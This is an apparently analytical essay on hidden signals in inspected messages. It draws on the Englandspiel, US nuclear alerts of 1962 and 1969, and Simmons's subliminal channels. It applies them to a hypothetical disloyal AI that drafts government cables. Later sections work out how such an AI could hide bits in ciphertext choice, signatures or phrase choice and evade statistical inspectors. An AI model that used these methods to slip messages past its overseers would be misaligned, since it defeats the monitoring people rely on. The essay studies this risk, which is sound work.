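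Even this comparison needs some care, because the German memoirs disagree about Van der Reyden. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), named after the Abwehr's code name for the operation, checked Giskes's book against German papers and the memoir of Joseph Schreieder, Giskes's counterpart in the security police. Giskes wrote that he had only heard of Van der Reyden's arrest. Schreieder wrote that Giskes had helped persuade Van der Reyden to call London, and that London had not answered. The German papers supported Schreieder, and the CIA's analyst concluded that Giskes was lying to protect Van der Reyden, who was still alive.

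The analyst also found invented descriptive details in both Germans' accounts of the night Baatsen landed. Giskes remembered a small crescent moon among clouds, while Schreieder remembered a moon so bright that he could drive without headlights. The dialogue and atmosphere in their accounts therefore deserve little trust, though the German papers confirm the outline of the operation.

### What it cost

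London announced new agents over the radios that the Germans controlled, and the Germans chose the landing grounds and met the agents there. Some agents were radio operators, and the Germans could use their sets too. By late October 1942 the deception was running on twelve channels. The Spectator noted that the Germans controlled more than fourteen radio links in all, with just six police operators working them.

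Becker and Becker count 51 Dutch agents whom SOE dropped and the Germans captured. Malcher, in *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*, counts 56 who parachuted to the waiting Germans. The difference may come from including agents from other services, since the prison at Haaren held 56 agents in August 1943, 48 from SOE and eight from MI6.

Most of the captured agents died. Giskes had obtained a written guarantee from Himmler's security headquarters that they would not be killed, but the headquarters did not honour it. The Germans executed seven at Rawitsch in April 1944. That September, they killed 40 Dutch agents in two days at the Mauthausen concentration camp, most of them caught in the Englandspiel. Lauwers survived. De Jong put the total at 130 dead and more than 200 imprisoned, including members of the Dutch resistance, but historians still dispute the figure. Britain also lost 12 aircraft and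 83 airmen on flights to the Netherlands.

Giskes ended the game in April 1944 with a mocking message to SOE's Dutch section. The message complained in awkward English that the section was "trying to make business in Netherlands without our assistance". In his book, Giskes says he sent it over several circuits on 1 April. The CIA found from his memorandum that he sent it over one circuit that day, another on 3 April and part of it over a third on 4 April, after which London refused further contact.

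### Messages with too few errors

Leo Marks, SOE's 22-year-old head of codes, became suspicious because, in his words, "we had never received an indecipherable message from Holland", not because of security checks. Agents encoded their messages by hand, in a hurry, while German detection teams searched for their transmitters. They were bound to make mistakes, some of which made a message impossible to decode.

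Marks's argument was statistical. If, to use an invented figure, one in ten messages from a frightened agent could not be decoded, a run of 50 good ones would happen by luck about once in 200 times (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Any realistic error rate would make a long enough run of perfect messages suspicious. Such a run would not by itself prove a capture, because unusually well-trained agents might also produce one. But SOE's Dutch agents were not well trained, and a German at a quiet desk would have had little trouble encoding correctly.

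The Dutch section dismissed the idea, and Marks's superior, Brigadier Nicholls, asked for proof. Marks then sent the Netherlands a message encoded so badly that only a trained codebreaker could have read it. A real agent should have asked London to repeat it, but none did. Marks thought there was "no other conceivable explanation" than capture. An agent in danger might also have put an unreadable message aside, but the lack of a request was a reasonable ground for alarm.

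The sign-off test was better because London started it, so it did not depend on a prisoner remembering to leave something out. German operators ended their transmissions with HH, for "Heil Hitler". Marks had a message to the Netherlands signed off with HH, and the operator there sent HH back at once. A free Dutch agent would have had no such reflex, though the reply showed only who was working one radio at one moment.

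All this rests on Marks's own recollections, and his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*, came out only in 1998. Malcher, who quotes him, sometimes gets details wrong, such as who was in charge of the Dutch section in 1941. Marks's account also presents him as the one person who was right. His reasoning is sound whether or not he remembered every test correctly, but it is less certain how clearly he explained it to his superiors at the time.

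### Why London carried on

In 1949 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry asked the British what had gone wrong. Ivo Mallet, a Foreign Office official, listed four possible explanations: treachery; a plan to wipe out the agents; a plan to sacrifice them so that the Germans would trust Schreieder as a future British double agent; and stupidity, laziness or carelessness. He found no evidence of treachery and thought the last explanation was the least unlikely.

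Plenty of evidence points to incompetence. SOE had grown quickly, and many of its agents and receiving staff had too little training. Clerks often sent on decoded messages without the required note that someone had checked the sender's identity. The Dutch colonel in London who helped supply the agents saw only summaries of their telegrams, and may not have known what a security check was. *Holland*, part of SOE's once-secret official history, refers to SOE's "early blunders" in the Netherlands, though it partly blames the country's geography.

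The Foreign Office told the Dutch that messages were often too garbled to show whether a check was missing, that many agents forgot their instructions, and that SOE's experience elsewhere had taught it not to treat checks as decisive. But the Foreign Office also wanted to release as few awkward facts as possible, and blaming the agents suited it. Lauwers told the inquiry that his instructors had put great stress on the checks, and his 17 correct messages make it hard to believe that he had forgotten his instructions.

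The Spectator also argued that an experienced operator knows a colleague's touch on the Morse key as surely as a listener knows a BBC announcer's voice, so London should have noticed when Germans took over. The Foreign Office had already told the Dutch in 1949 that only the most expert listener could tell, and that a machine for measuring an operator's touch was not yet in use at the time. Lauwers worked his own radio for the first seven months, so the argument has more force for the period after that, when German operators had replaced him and others.

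People in London did notice warning signs, so carelessness does not explain everything. Blizard heard about the missing check and found excuses for it, and somebody marked Van Hemert's telegrams. Van Der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call this "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought. He adds that SOE's other sections also failed to heed signs that the Germans had turned their radios. Even the Foreign Office conceded that officers who run secret operations resist the idea that the enemy has their agent. SOE had particular reason to resist it, because rivals in Whitehall twice threatened its existence and it badly needed results.

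The later warnings fit this explanation. In June 1943 a message from the Netherlands reported that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists, and investigators in London mostly questioned whether its source was reliable. Two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from Haaren that August and got word to London from Switzerland in November. Giskes had already radioed that the Gestapo had caught them and made them German spies. British investigators now accepted that something was badly wrong in the Netherlands, but when the two men reached England in February 1944, SOE had them arrested, and they were not freed until June.

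In *Dossier Nordpol. Het Englandspiel onder de loep*, Wolters (2003) argues the opposite, that the British were deceiving the Germans. In this account, MI6 and the committee that ran double agents learned of Lauwers's capture and used his radio to mislead the enemy, without telling SOE's Dutch section. They wanted to hold German troops in the west and suggest an attack near Calais. This would explain why London ignored so many warnings. Lauwers always believed that the British had sacrificed the agents. In 1949 John Godfrey, a former head of naval intelligence, also hinted to the Foreign Office that the real explanation could hardly be published.

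The evidence against a British game is much stronger. Becker and Becker say that Wolters's conclusions rest on no established fact. The Allies had not chosen an invasion site in 1942, and nothing suggests that the Germans enlarged their garrison because of the Englandspiel. The British burned SOE's telegrams from every country, so the loss of the Dutch ones is not evidence of a special secret. Godfrey's hint led to no evidence, and another leading advocate of the theory, Pieter Hans Hoets, later withdrew it. MI6 cut off its own captured radios when it could have used them for such a game, which also counts against Wolters's theory. Incompetence and tunnel vision together explain the record well enough, and tunnel vision better explains why the disaster lasted so long.

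### How far the case carries over

Giskes's staff were attentive and knew British codes, yet they sent London messages in which their prisoner announced his capture. Closer attention would not have helped, because a correct spelling looks the same whether or not it is a signal. Having a German send the messages did not help either, because he could leave out CAU and GHT but could not insert a check that Van Hemert had kept to himself.

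Supervision partly worked, since the Germans cut short the warning about "Jerry" and, with London's help, got Jordaan's check. If Lauwers misremembered CAU and GHT, the missing checks are the only signals that certainly reached London. The case is therefore good evidence that experts can miss a signal that depends on a private rule, but weaker evidence that they would miss one that is spelled out.

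MI6 noticed such a signal and acted on it, so SOE's failure doesn't show that a receiver will usually miss one. The extra letters and the missing checks failed as warnings for different reasons. An AI that saw every letter of the raw traffic might well have spotted "caught", but one that worked from SOE's cleaned-up transcripts would not have seen it. Blizard knew about the missing check but thought a slip more likely than a capture, and an AI that made that assumption would make the same mistake.

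Lauwers was also writing to friends, who had agreed a code with him, had his earlier messages for comparison, and would have wanted to know that he was a prisoner. A sending AI would be writing to an enemy that had agreed no code with it and had good reason to suspect a trick. The AI would have one advantage over Lauwers, because a ministry that lets an AI draft its cables presumably thinks the AI is on its side. Giskes knew that Lauwers was not on his, and put a man beside him for that reason.

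## Who decides what a military signal tells the enemy?

Governments normally trust their own officers far more than Giskes trusted Lauwers, and let them decide much of how an order goes out, including its channel, timing, wording and the activity that accompanies it. A listening enemy can notice all of these. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American general may have added a message of his own to a nuclear alert. In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a secret alert for the Soviet Union to notice, and the officers who carried it out did not know what it was meant to convey.

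### General Power's announcement

American forces measure their readiness on the Defense Condition (DEFCON) scale, which the Pentagon devised in 1959, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. The scale runs from 5, the peacetime level, to 1, which means nuclear war is imminent. When President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he also raised American forces to DEFCON 3. Wright (2015) explains in *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that raising the alert level sets forces moving around the world, where Soviet monitors would see them. Kennedy meant to raise the level in careful steps to show Moscow that he was ready to act but still in control.

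At 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the blockade took effect, General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC), moved his forces to DEFCON 2 (time from Sherwin, 2020, *Gambling with armageddon*). SAC ran America's long-range nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and it had never gone to that level before.

Power's authority for the alert is a separate matter from his authority to announce it the way he did. Wright says that the commanders of SAC and Air Defense Command could take this step without the president's approval, and that Kennedy was reportedly furious. The Arms Control Association attributes the alert to the Kennedy administration. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis and later one of its leading historians, also held that Power had been ordered to go to full alert. So did the political scientist Scott Sagan in *The Limits of Safety*, a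 1993 book about accidents and near-accidents in American nuclear forces. Garthoff and Sagan studied the alert in much more detail than Wright's short article does, so Power probably had authority for it.

Garthoff objected to how the alert was announced. SAC would normally have encrypted messages about a change in its alert level. In his account, Power sent the announcement unencrypted on his own initiative, without the prior knowledge of the president, the defense secretary or the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services). Nobody had told Power how to announce the alert, and Garthoff thought he had used the chance to rub in how far ahead the Americans were. The story has since spread widely. A hobbyist's blog, JFK+50's *Cuban Missile Crisis Day 9* (2013), repeats that Power used "non-scrambled, open radio channels", but it adds no evidence about who had approved this.

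Power's motive is harder to establish than the fact of the broadcast. In a message that Sagan printed, Power told his commanders that the situation was serious and that they were well prepared, asked for strict security and calm judgment, and said that anyone unsure what to do should contact headquarters if there was time. This does not read like a taunt, and a general worried about accidents might well have said it. Plain speech would also have reached every base quickly. But a Soviet listener would have learned that SAC was ready for war, so Power may have meant to prevent accidents, to signal to the Soviets, or both.

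In his recollections, Power obeyed orders exactly. Power (1964), in *Thomas S. Power Oral History Interview*, told the analyst Daniel Ellsberg that during the 1960 election campaign he had kept to an order not to discuss war plans or intelligence with Kennedy, although it made his answers sound bland and a senator chided him for it. He also said that in late 1961 he had given Kennedy an estimate of 200 to 400 Soviet missiles, when the national estimate was 10 to 25. If he still believed anything like that a year later, he had less reason to gloat over Soviet weakness than Garthoff supposed. But even if Power followed orders exactly, he might have felt free to do as he liked on matters the orders didn't cover.

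The same interview also covers a speech Power gave in New York in about January 1960, in which he imagined 100 well-aimed Soviet missiles virtually wiping out America's nuclear forces. The Defense Department, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs had all cleared the speech in advance, after making many changes, but they misjudged how the public would react. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, later told Power that the speech had caused him more trouble than everything else that had happened to him in Washington.

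The Soviet reaction in 1962 also does not show how much the open channel mattered. According to Wright, Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sensed that events were getting out of hand and kept his forces from responding. But he also faced a blockade and the alert itself, which his monitors could have detected without hearing Power. As soon as Kennedy announced the blockade, two days before SAC reached DEFCON 2, Khrushchev understood that his plan had failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Noon* (2012).

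### One government, several senders

Other people also sent Moscow messages that week without asking their leaders. On 26 October the head of British Bomber Command extended an unrelated exercise and brought his aircraft to roughly the equivalent of DEFCON 2. Wright says he did so without authorisation from London, and that Soviet intelligence probably took it for part of a common plan to prepare a nuclear strike. On the same day the US Air Force launched a missile from Vandenberg, a base in California, in a routine test. It carried a dummy warhead, but the base had been fitting real ones to other missiles, and Soviet monitors might have taken the launch for the start of an attack. Kennedy did not know about the test, which nobody had intended as a signal or thought to cancel.

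The Americans had the same difficulty interpreting Soviet actions. On 27 October a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Moscow had refused permission to fire on these flights, but the Soviet commander in Cuba could not be found and his deputy gave the order. The US Air Force wanted to bomb the battery in reply, which would have meant retaliating for a decision Khrushchev never made, but Kennedy refused.

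Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, describes political agency in the crisis as dispersed across many layers of both militaries. The other side's intelligence service sees the combined result and is likely to attribute all of it to one government with one plan. This habit would probably help conceal an AI's addition to official traffic, because the rival's officials, if they noticed it at all, would look for a policy behind it before they suspected the software.

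### The order of October 1969

Nixon's alert was officially called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. The Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969) contains the papers that started it, including an outline plan, the first cables to commanders and an 11 October memorandum to Nixon from the defense secretary, Melvin Laird. The actions were to be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". They were to cost nothing extra, need no consultation with allies and leave the DEFCON level unchanged. If journalists asked, spokesmen were to say that the forces were only testing their readiness.

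The main events were these:

| Date in October 1969 | Measure |
|---|---|
| 13 | SAC stops training flights and puts more bombers on alert on the ground |
| 15 | Forces in Europe, South Korea and elsewhere stop training flights; the Sixth Fleet, in the Mediterranean, keeps its radio transmissions to a minimum |
| 16–17 | A naval task force begins operating in the Sea of Japan; three ships sail for the Gulf of Aden |
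| 18 | SAC resumes flying |
| 20 | The destroyer *Orleck* shadows the *Svirsk*, a Soviet merchant ship heading for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong |
| 25 | SAC stops training flights again |
| 27 | Bombers carrying nuclear weapons begin an airborne alert over eastern Alaska |
| 30 | The Joint Chiefs end the test |

Much of the signal consisted of deliberate omissions, like Lauwers's missing spelling mistakes. The planners had SAC start two days before everyone else so that readiness would seem to build up over several days, and they silenced the Sixth Fleet to "create impression of unusual fleet activity". The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, explains that the planners left out SAC's long-range missiles because those were always on high alert. Any increase in their readiness would have looked normal.

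Under the plan, the flying ban was to last until American intelligence saw that the Soviets had noticed it, and a special intelligence watch began looking for signs that they had. The planners wanted the Soviets to see "increased US readiness for confrontation" without feeling threatened. This was hard to achieve because the difference between those two impressions would depend mainly on how a Soviet analyst interpreted the signal.

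### What the commanders knew

The cables attributed the test to "higher authority" and gave only one reason for it, a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. Burr and Kimball, the historians who did most to uncover the alert, write in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002) that nobody expected a confrontation and that later orders soon dropped the word. SAC's historian recorded that the command received no information about the test's "origin or purpose". SAC officers guessed that the test was connected to Vietnam and to a speech Nixon was due to give on 3 November.

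General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed the cables but was hardly better informed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes a memorandum he sent Laird a week after the alert ended. He wrote that success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown", and suggested that at least he, Laird and the senior commanders should know them next time.

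Yet Wheeler had asked these same commanders, who did not know what the signal meant, to propose further actions. Admiral John McCain, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, suggested raising his fleet's readiness and advised against extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because of the risk to the aircraft. His ideas went into the next set of orders. In a covering memorandum, *Additional Actions for US Military Readiness Tests*, Wheeler (1969) promised Laird "an increase in intensity of signals received by the Soviets".

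The officers did not always send what the White House ordered, either. Sagan and Suri (2003) found that officers fought some of Nixon's orders, ignored or partly carried out others, and applied still others with extra vigour where that suited their commands. They called the result "the worst of all worlds" because the alert was both dangerous and ineffective. Their paper, *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, describes the operation as "loosely coupled" to the president's orders, with many details reflecting what commanders and lower-level officials wanted. The historical record therefore doesn't show officers obediently relaying a message they could not read. Wheeler himself dropped the shadowing of Soviet merchant ships to save money, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and his aide Alexander Haig had it restored.

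The readiness test Nixon ordered also overlapped with High Heels, a worldwide exercise in which commanders would practise nuclear war procedures. The Pentagon had scheduled the exercise well before his order. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) warned that the Soviets might intercept an exercise message about using nuclear weapons while they were also watching bombers stand down and fleets go silent. Either activity could pass for routine, but the two together "could cause a hazardous situation". Laird wanted to postpone the readiness test, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in Washington. Different people had approved the two programmes, and only someone who knew about both could see the danger of running them at the same time.

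### Vietnam or China?

Historians have offered two explanations for the alert. The better-known one is that Nixon wanted Moscow to believe he might do something extreme in Vietnam, so that the Soviets would press North Vietnam to make concessions in the Paris peace talks. He called this kind of threat his "madman" theory. The other explanation is that he was warning the Soviet Union not to attack China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border that year, and American intelligence reports indicated that Soviet leaders were considering a strike.

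The evidence for Vietnam is stronger. On 17 October, while the alert was under way, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, noted in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam. In July Nixon had privately warned the North Vietnamese of "measures of great consequence and force" if they did not settle by 1 November. Wheeler's staff told him that Kissinger wanted the alert to show the Soviets that America was getting ready for any eventuality "on or about 1 November 1969". The match with Nixon's deadline would be a strange coincidence if China had been the main concern.

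A remark in Kissinger's memoirs may support the Chinese explanation. He wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against Chinese facilities. That could refer to the alert, which the memoirs do not otherwise mention, or to something else. Kissinger also wrote it years later, when helping China would have sounded better than bluffing over Vietnam.

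The State Department's historians could read the whole classified file, but they wrote in their official 2011 volume of documents that the record "offers no definitive explanation". Burr and Kimball have since published more papers that point to Vietnam, and a warning about China may have been a secondary aim. Soviet analysts had much less to go on than historians with the president's own files. They couldn't tell from a grounded bomber in Nebraska which country it was meant to protect or frighten. Of all the measures, only the shadowing of ships bound for Haiphong clearly pointed to Vietnam.

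Nixon had already tried to frighten Hanoi this way once that year. In the spring and summer, the US Navy practised laying mines at Subic Bay in the Philippines so that North Vietnam would think it was about to mine Haiphong. Hanoi made no concessions. But two US Senate investigators, one of them the journalist Walter Pincus, learned that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the base, and remembered that Nixon had talked during his election campaign of mining the port. An officer assured them that the training was routine, but they did not believe him and reported to the Senate that the war might be about to escalate. They had drawn roughly the conclusion Nixon intended for the North Vietnamese, although he had wanted to hide the signal from Americans like them.

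### What Moscow noticed

The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (27 October 1969) is the clearest surviving assessment, though parts are redacted. Analysts reviewed unusual Soviet and Chinese military activity since 13 October and found only one item, now redacted, that seemed clearly related to the alert. Even that might have been a response to something more local. They saw no general alert in the Soviet Union, no "acute concern", and no mention of the American posture in Soviet diplomacy or the press.

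The analysts had trouble identifying Soviet reactions because so much else was happening. The High Heels exercise had begun, and the Soviets knew about it. There was also a separate exercise in the Aegean, a crisis in Lebanon and a coup in Somalia. The Chinese had gone on alert too, for reasons the CIA did not know, as China and the Soviet Union opened border talks. One Soviet move came less than two hours after SAC stopped flying, and the analysts dismissed it partly because that was too soon for a reaction.

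On 21 October two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned round to join other Soviet vessels near Somalia. Wheeler told Laird the next day that the Soviet navy had noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping them there. The CIA agreed that the Soviets had almost certainly seen the ships. But Somalia's president had been assassinated on 15 October, and the coup took place the day the Soviet ships turned round, so the analysts thought Moscow was reacting to local events rather than to a worldwide alert. The Soviets could therefore have seen every part of the signal in that area and thought it was about Somalia.

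Kissinger was more hopeful. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see Nixon, Kissinger told Haldeman that the request might be the "big break" on Vietnam. On 20 October he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that the operation was producing "little twitches" and had a 30 percent chance of success. Eighty minutes later he told another friend 10 percent. Kissinger had helped plan the signal and had American intelligence watching for a response, yet he could not settle on an estimate. An AI would also have a hard time judging the response to a signal of its own.

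The CIA's verdict needs some caution because its analysts wrote just as the nuclear-armed flights, the most alarming measure, were beginning. A DIA report from the following day is too heavily censored to help. As of 2023, however, the National Security Archive knew of no Soviet memoir or document that showed awareness of the alert, and it concluded that the alert had changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in the talks. The Los Angeles Times report *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* offered three possible reasons for the lack of effect: the Soviets did not care, had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or never noticed.

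### An AI with the same discretion

If Garthoff was right about Power, a subordinate with a lawful order told the enemy something extra by choosing how to announce it. An AI that sends alert traffic could do the same. An officer could tell it to report a new alert level and find nothing wrong with the text, but the AI could still send the message on an unencrypted circuit, repeat it on a second one, or send it an hour before a foreign minister was due to speak.

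Power's signal was easy to discover afterwards, since anyone who knew SAC's procedures could ask why he had not encrypted the message. An AI that wanted to avoid that question would need a less conspicuous signal, which the enemy would be more likely to miss. Its signal would also have to mean something different from the official one. If Power added anything to the official message, it was emphasis, and the Soviets could understand "we are ready for war" without any prior arrangement. "My government is bluffing" is much harder to convey by sending a true message on an unusual channel, and a Soviet analyst in 1962 would surely have taken Power's openness to mean the opposite.

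The 1969 alert raises a different problem, because an AI could send the wrong message while trying to obey. Suppose its owners tell it to schedule activity that the enemy will notice but not find threatening, without telling it why. It might send destroyers after freighters bound for Haiphong if it guesses that the signal is about Vietnam, or move more ships into the Sea of Japan if it guesses China. Both schedules satisfy the order, and an officer as poorly informed as Wheeler could not tell which was right.

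A disloyal AI would benefit from the same order. Its owners would have asked for unusual patterns, so an unusual pattern would not count against it, and the people reviewing its schedule would have no stated purpose to compare the pattern with. Telling both the AI and its reviewers the purpose would make a stray choice easier to spot, but it would also give the AI a secret the enemy would want. In 1969, that secret was that the president had no settled plan to carry out the threat.

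## How can a fully inspected message carry a second one?

A reviewer who has not been told what a message is for, like General Wheeler in 1969, can easily overlook something extra in it. In 1978 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, found that reviewers could miss a second message even if they knew exactly what each message was for and could read all of it. He called the route the second message took a subliminal channel.

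### Counting missiles without finding them

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes how the United States looked for a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, gives more detail in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his security textbook. Giant trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and nobody watching could tell a loaded truck from an empty one. The Soviets would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying the missiles. A sealed Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign the answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

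Moscow needed the message to carry a signature that it could verify and the Americans could not forge. Otherwise, the Americans could falsely report that a silo was empty. Washington needed to be sure that the message contained only a yes or a no, because the trucks would be pointless if the sensor could also send its location. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 2^10 = 1,024 silos, and Simmons realised that the signature could carry them.

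Parts of this story are doubtful. Klaus Schmeh, who writes about the history of codes, retold it on ScienceBlogs in 2018 from a chapter that Simmons wrote some 20 years after the events, with illustrations based on old notes he no longer understood. In Schmeh's version, the SALT II arms treaty limited the Americans to 100 Minuteman missiles and 1,000 launch sites. But the two governments did not sign SALT II until June 1979, and it set equal overall limits on each side's long-range weapons, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* (1981).

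One of Schmeh's readers suspected that Simmons had confused Minuteman with a newer missile, the MX, but the numbers don't fit the MX plan either. Time's *Or, how the Pentagon plans to protect its nuclear missiles* described 200 MX missiles in 4,600 shelters, whose roofs would slide back so that Soviet satellites could count them. In 1981 GAO, the congressional auditor, discussed the view ports in the MX design and thought them unnecessary. Neither the sliding roofs nor the view ports needed a Soviet sensor. However, the Office of Technology Assessment also considered spreading Minuteman missiles among many shelters, so Simmons may have remembered the missile correctly.

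*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), written much closer to the events, traces the idea to treaty verification, and specifically to a proposed ban on nuclear tests, but does not mention silos. The treaty background is therefore reasonably well supported, even if the detail about 100 missiles is not. The mathematics works regardless of what happened in 1978. According to Schmeh, the NSA accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent, and Simmons said the government dropped the shuffling scheme because of its cost.

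In the silo plan, the Americans were the inspector, the party that checks a message for hidden content before it is sent. Simmons also explained the problem with a story about two prisoners, which *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) retells. The prisoners may exchange messages only if the warden can read them, and they hide a second message in the part of the first that proves who wrote it.

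Much like the Soviet sensor, a sending AI would sit inside one country and report to its rival past that country's inspectors. But Moscow designed its sensor and could put a secret in it before anyone sealed it. A foreign power does not normally have that kind of access to a ministry's AI.

### Two ciphertexts for one message

Simmons's simplest example hides one bit. The sender has a 48-bit message and adds 16 zeros to the end, making 64 bits, and then encrypts the whole with a secret key. The receiver decrypts it and accepts it as genuine only if it ends in the 16 zeros. The inspector also has the decryption key, which is different from the encryption key, and so can read every message before passing it on but cannot write one. (In older ciphers one key does both jobs. The inspector then has to wait for the key until the message has gone, and trust the sender in the meantime.)

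Of the 2^64 possible ciphertexts of this length, 2^48 decrypt to a message ending in 16 zeros. A forger who picks a ciphertext at random has a 1 in 2^16, or 1 in 65,536, chance of success.

Now suppose the cipher secretly has two encryption keys. They turn the same approved message into different ciphertexts, but the inspector's key decrypts both to the same text. The sender uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts the result again with each key, and sees which key reproduces the ciphertext that arrived. The inspector finds the approved text and the 16 zeros, has no reason to think the sender had a choice of ciphertexts, and concludes that the message contains nothing else. Simmons conceded that this is true, "technically speaking", but the choice of ciphertext carries the extra bit.

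The bit has a price. The receiver must now accept two ciphertexts for every message, so a random forgery is twice as likely to succeed. Each further hidden bit doubles the chance again:

| Hidden bits in each message | Ciphertexts the receiver accepts | Chance that a random forgery succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^48 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1 | 2^49 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 10 | 2^58 | 1 in 64 |
| 15 | 2^63 | 1 in 2 |

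The sender can, in effect, divide the 16 authentication bits between protection against forgery and hidden content. A sensor that put its whole ten-bit address in one message would leave Moscow with six bits of protection against American forgeries. If it instead sent one bit of the address in each of ten messages, each message would keep 15 bits of protection. Simmons argued that, under reasonable conditions, detecting such a channel would be as hard for an inspector as breaking the cipher.

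### Signatures with room to spare

Newer signature schemes can carry a hidden message without giving up any of the bits that protect against forgery. In the two that Simmons examined, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, another third protects it against forgery, and the last third does nothing useful. Simmons put the hidden message in that last third, so as much information could travel secretly as openly.

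One of the schemes, by Taher ElGamal, has room for a hidden message in a number that is normally random. The signer has a permanent secret number u and picks a new random number r for each message m. The signer calculates a number x from r, then finds a number y such that ux + ry leaves the same remainder as m when divided by p − 1, where p is a public prime number. The signer sends m, x and y. Anyone can check the signature without knowing u or r, but a receiver who knows u can solve the equation for r. The signer can therefore send that receiver a hidden message by using it as r.

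In a small example, p = 11, so remainders come from dividing by 10, and u = 3. (Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long.) The sender wants to sign the open message 8 and hide a 7. With r = 7, the scheme gives x = 7 and y = 1. The equation holds because 3 × 7 + 7 × 1 = 28, which has remainder 8. The receiver calculates 8 − 3 × 7 = −13, which is 7 more than −20, a multiple of 10, so the remainder is the hidden 7.

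Anyone who knows u can also forge the sender's signature. That would not have worried Moscow, which owned both the sensor and the receiver. But a sending AI would have to give the enemy its own government's signing key, which would do far more harm than most hidden messages.

Anderson describes a method that avoids this, using the Digital Signature Algorithm, a later American standard. The signer and receiver agree on which ten bits of the signature to use, and the signer tries random numbers until those bits match the hidden message. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, so this takes about 1,024 attempts on average, which a computer can make in moments. The receiver needs to know only which bits to read.

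J. M. Pollard broke the other scheme in Simmons's paper, by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, within a week of the conference where Simmons presented his work. The first hidden channels carried only a couple of bits, but by 1998 Simmons could say that the most popular signature schemes might conceal a couple of hundred. He thought the danger extended to any redundant information that people add to a message for a good purpose, such as correcting errors or proving who sent it.

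An AI that only drafts cables probably could not control the signature, because separate equipment signs and encrypts the finished text. It would have to hide its signal in its choices within the text, and statistics would be the inspector's best tool for finding it. An AI that ran the communications system might be able to control the signature.

### What an inspector can learn by counting

An AI that hides bits in its choices may make those choices in unusual proportions, and an inspector with enough messages can count them. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) models steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another, and works out how well an inspector can tell whether a message is innocent or altered. The answer depends on the relative entropy between the two kinds of message, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. To calculate it,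 one divides each possible message's probability in innocent traffic by its probability in altered traffic, takes the logarithm to base 2, and averages the results over innocent traffic. The relative entropy is zero if each message has the same probability in both kinds of traffic.

Relative entropy measures how much the probability distribution of altered messages differs from that of ordinary ones. If it is at most e bits, an inspector who never raises a false alarm will miss an altered message with a probability of at least 2^−e. With e = 0.1, that probability is at least 2^−0.1, or about 93 percent.

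Suppose a ministry's AI normally ends nine cables in ten with "grateful for advice" and the rest with "please advise". It then starts to hide one bit in each cable by choosing between the two phrases, so it now uses each half the time. The relative entropy is 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, so the inspector will miss a single altered cable at least 69 percent of the time. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so for ten cables it is 5.3 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to about 2.5 percent.

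But this is only a minimum. In this example, the inspector would miss the signal every time. An honest AI could by chance write "please advise" in ten cables in a row, though the odds are one in ten billion. An inspector who will not risk a single false alarm can therefore never object to anything.

An inspector who accepts a few false alarms does much better. Suppose the inspector raises an alarm whenever "please advise" appears in at least five cables out of ten. This rule would catch the AI in 62 percent of batches and falsely flag about one in 600 batches from an honest AI. The State Department's 6,300 cables a day in 2023 would make 630 such batches, so the rule would produce roughly one false alarm a day, which is tolerable for one pair of phrases. But an inspector who doesn't know which phrases matter might have to watch a thousand pairs, and would face about a thousand false alarms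 a day.

The AI could also evade the test by keeping to its usual proportions. If it still wrote "please advise" in a tenth of its cables but chose which tenth, the relative entropy could be zero. Each cable would then carry at most 0.47 bits on average instead of one, because the odds between the two choices are nine to one rather than even. Cachin proved that perfectly hidden schemes exist when innocent traffic meets certain conditions.

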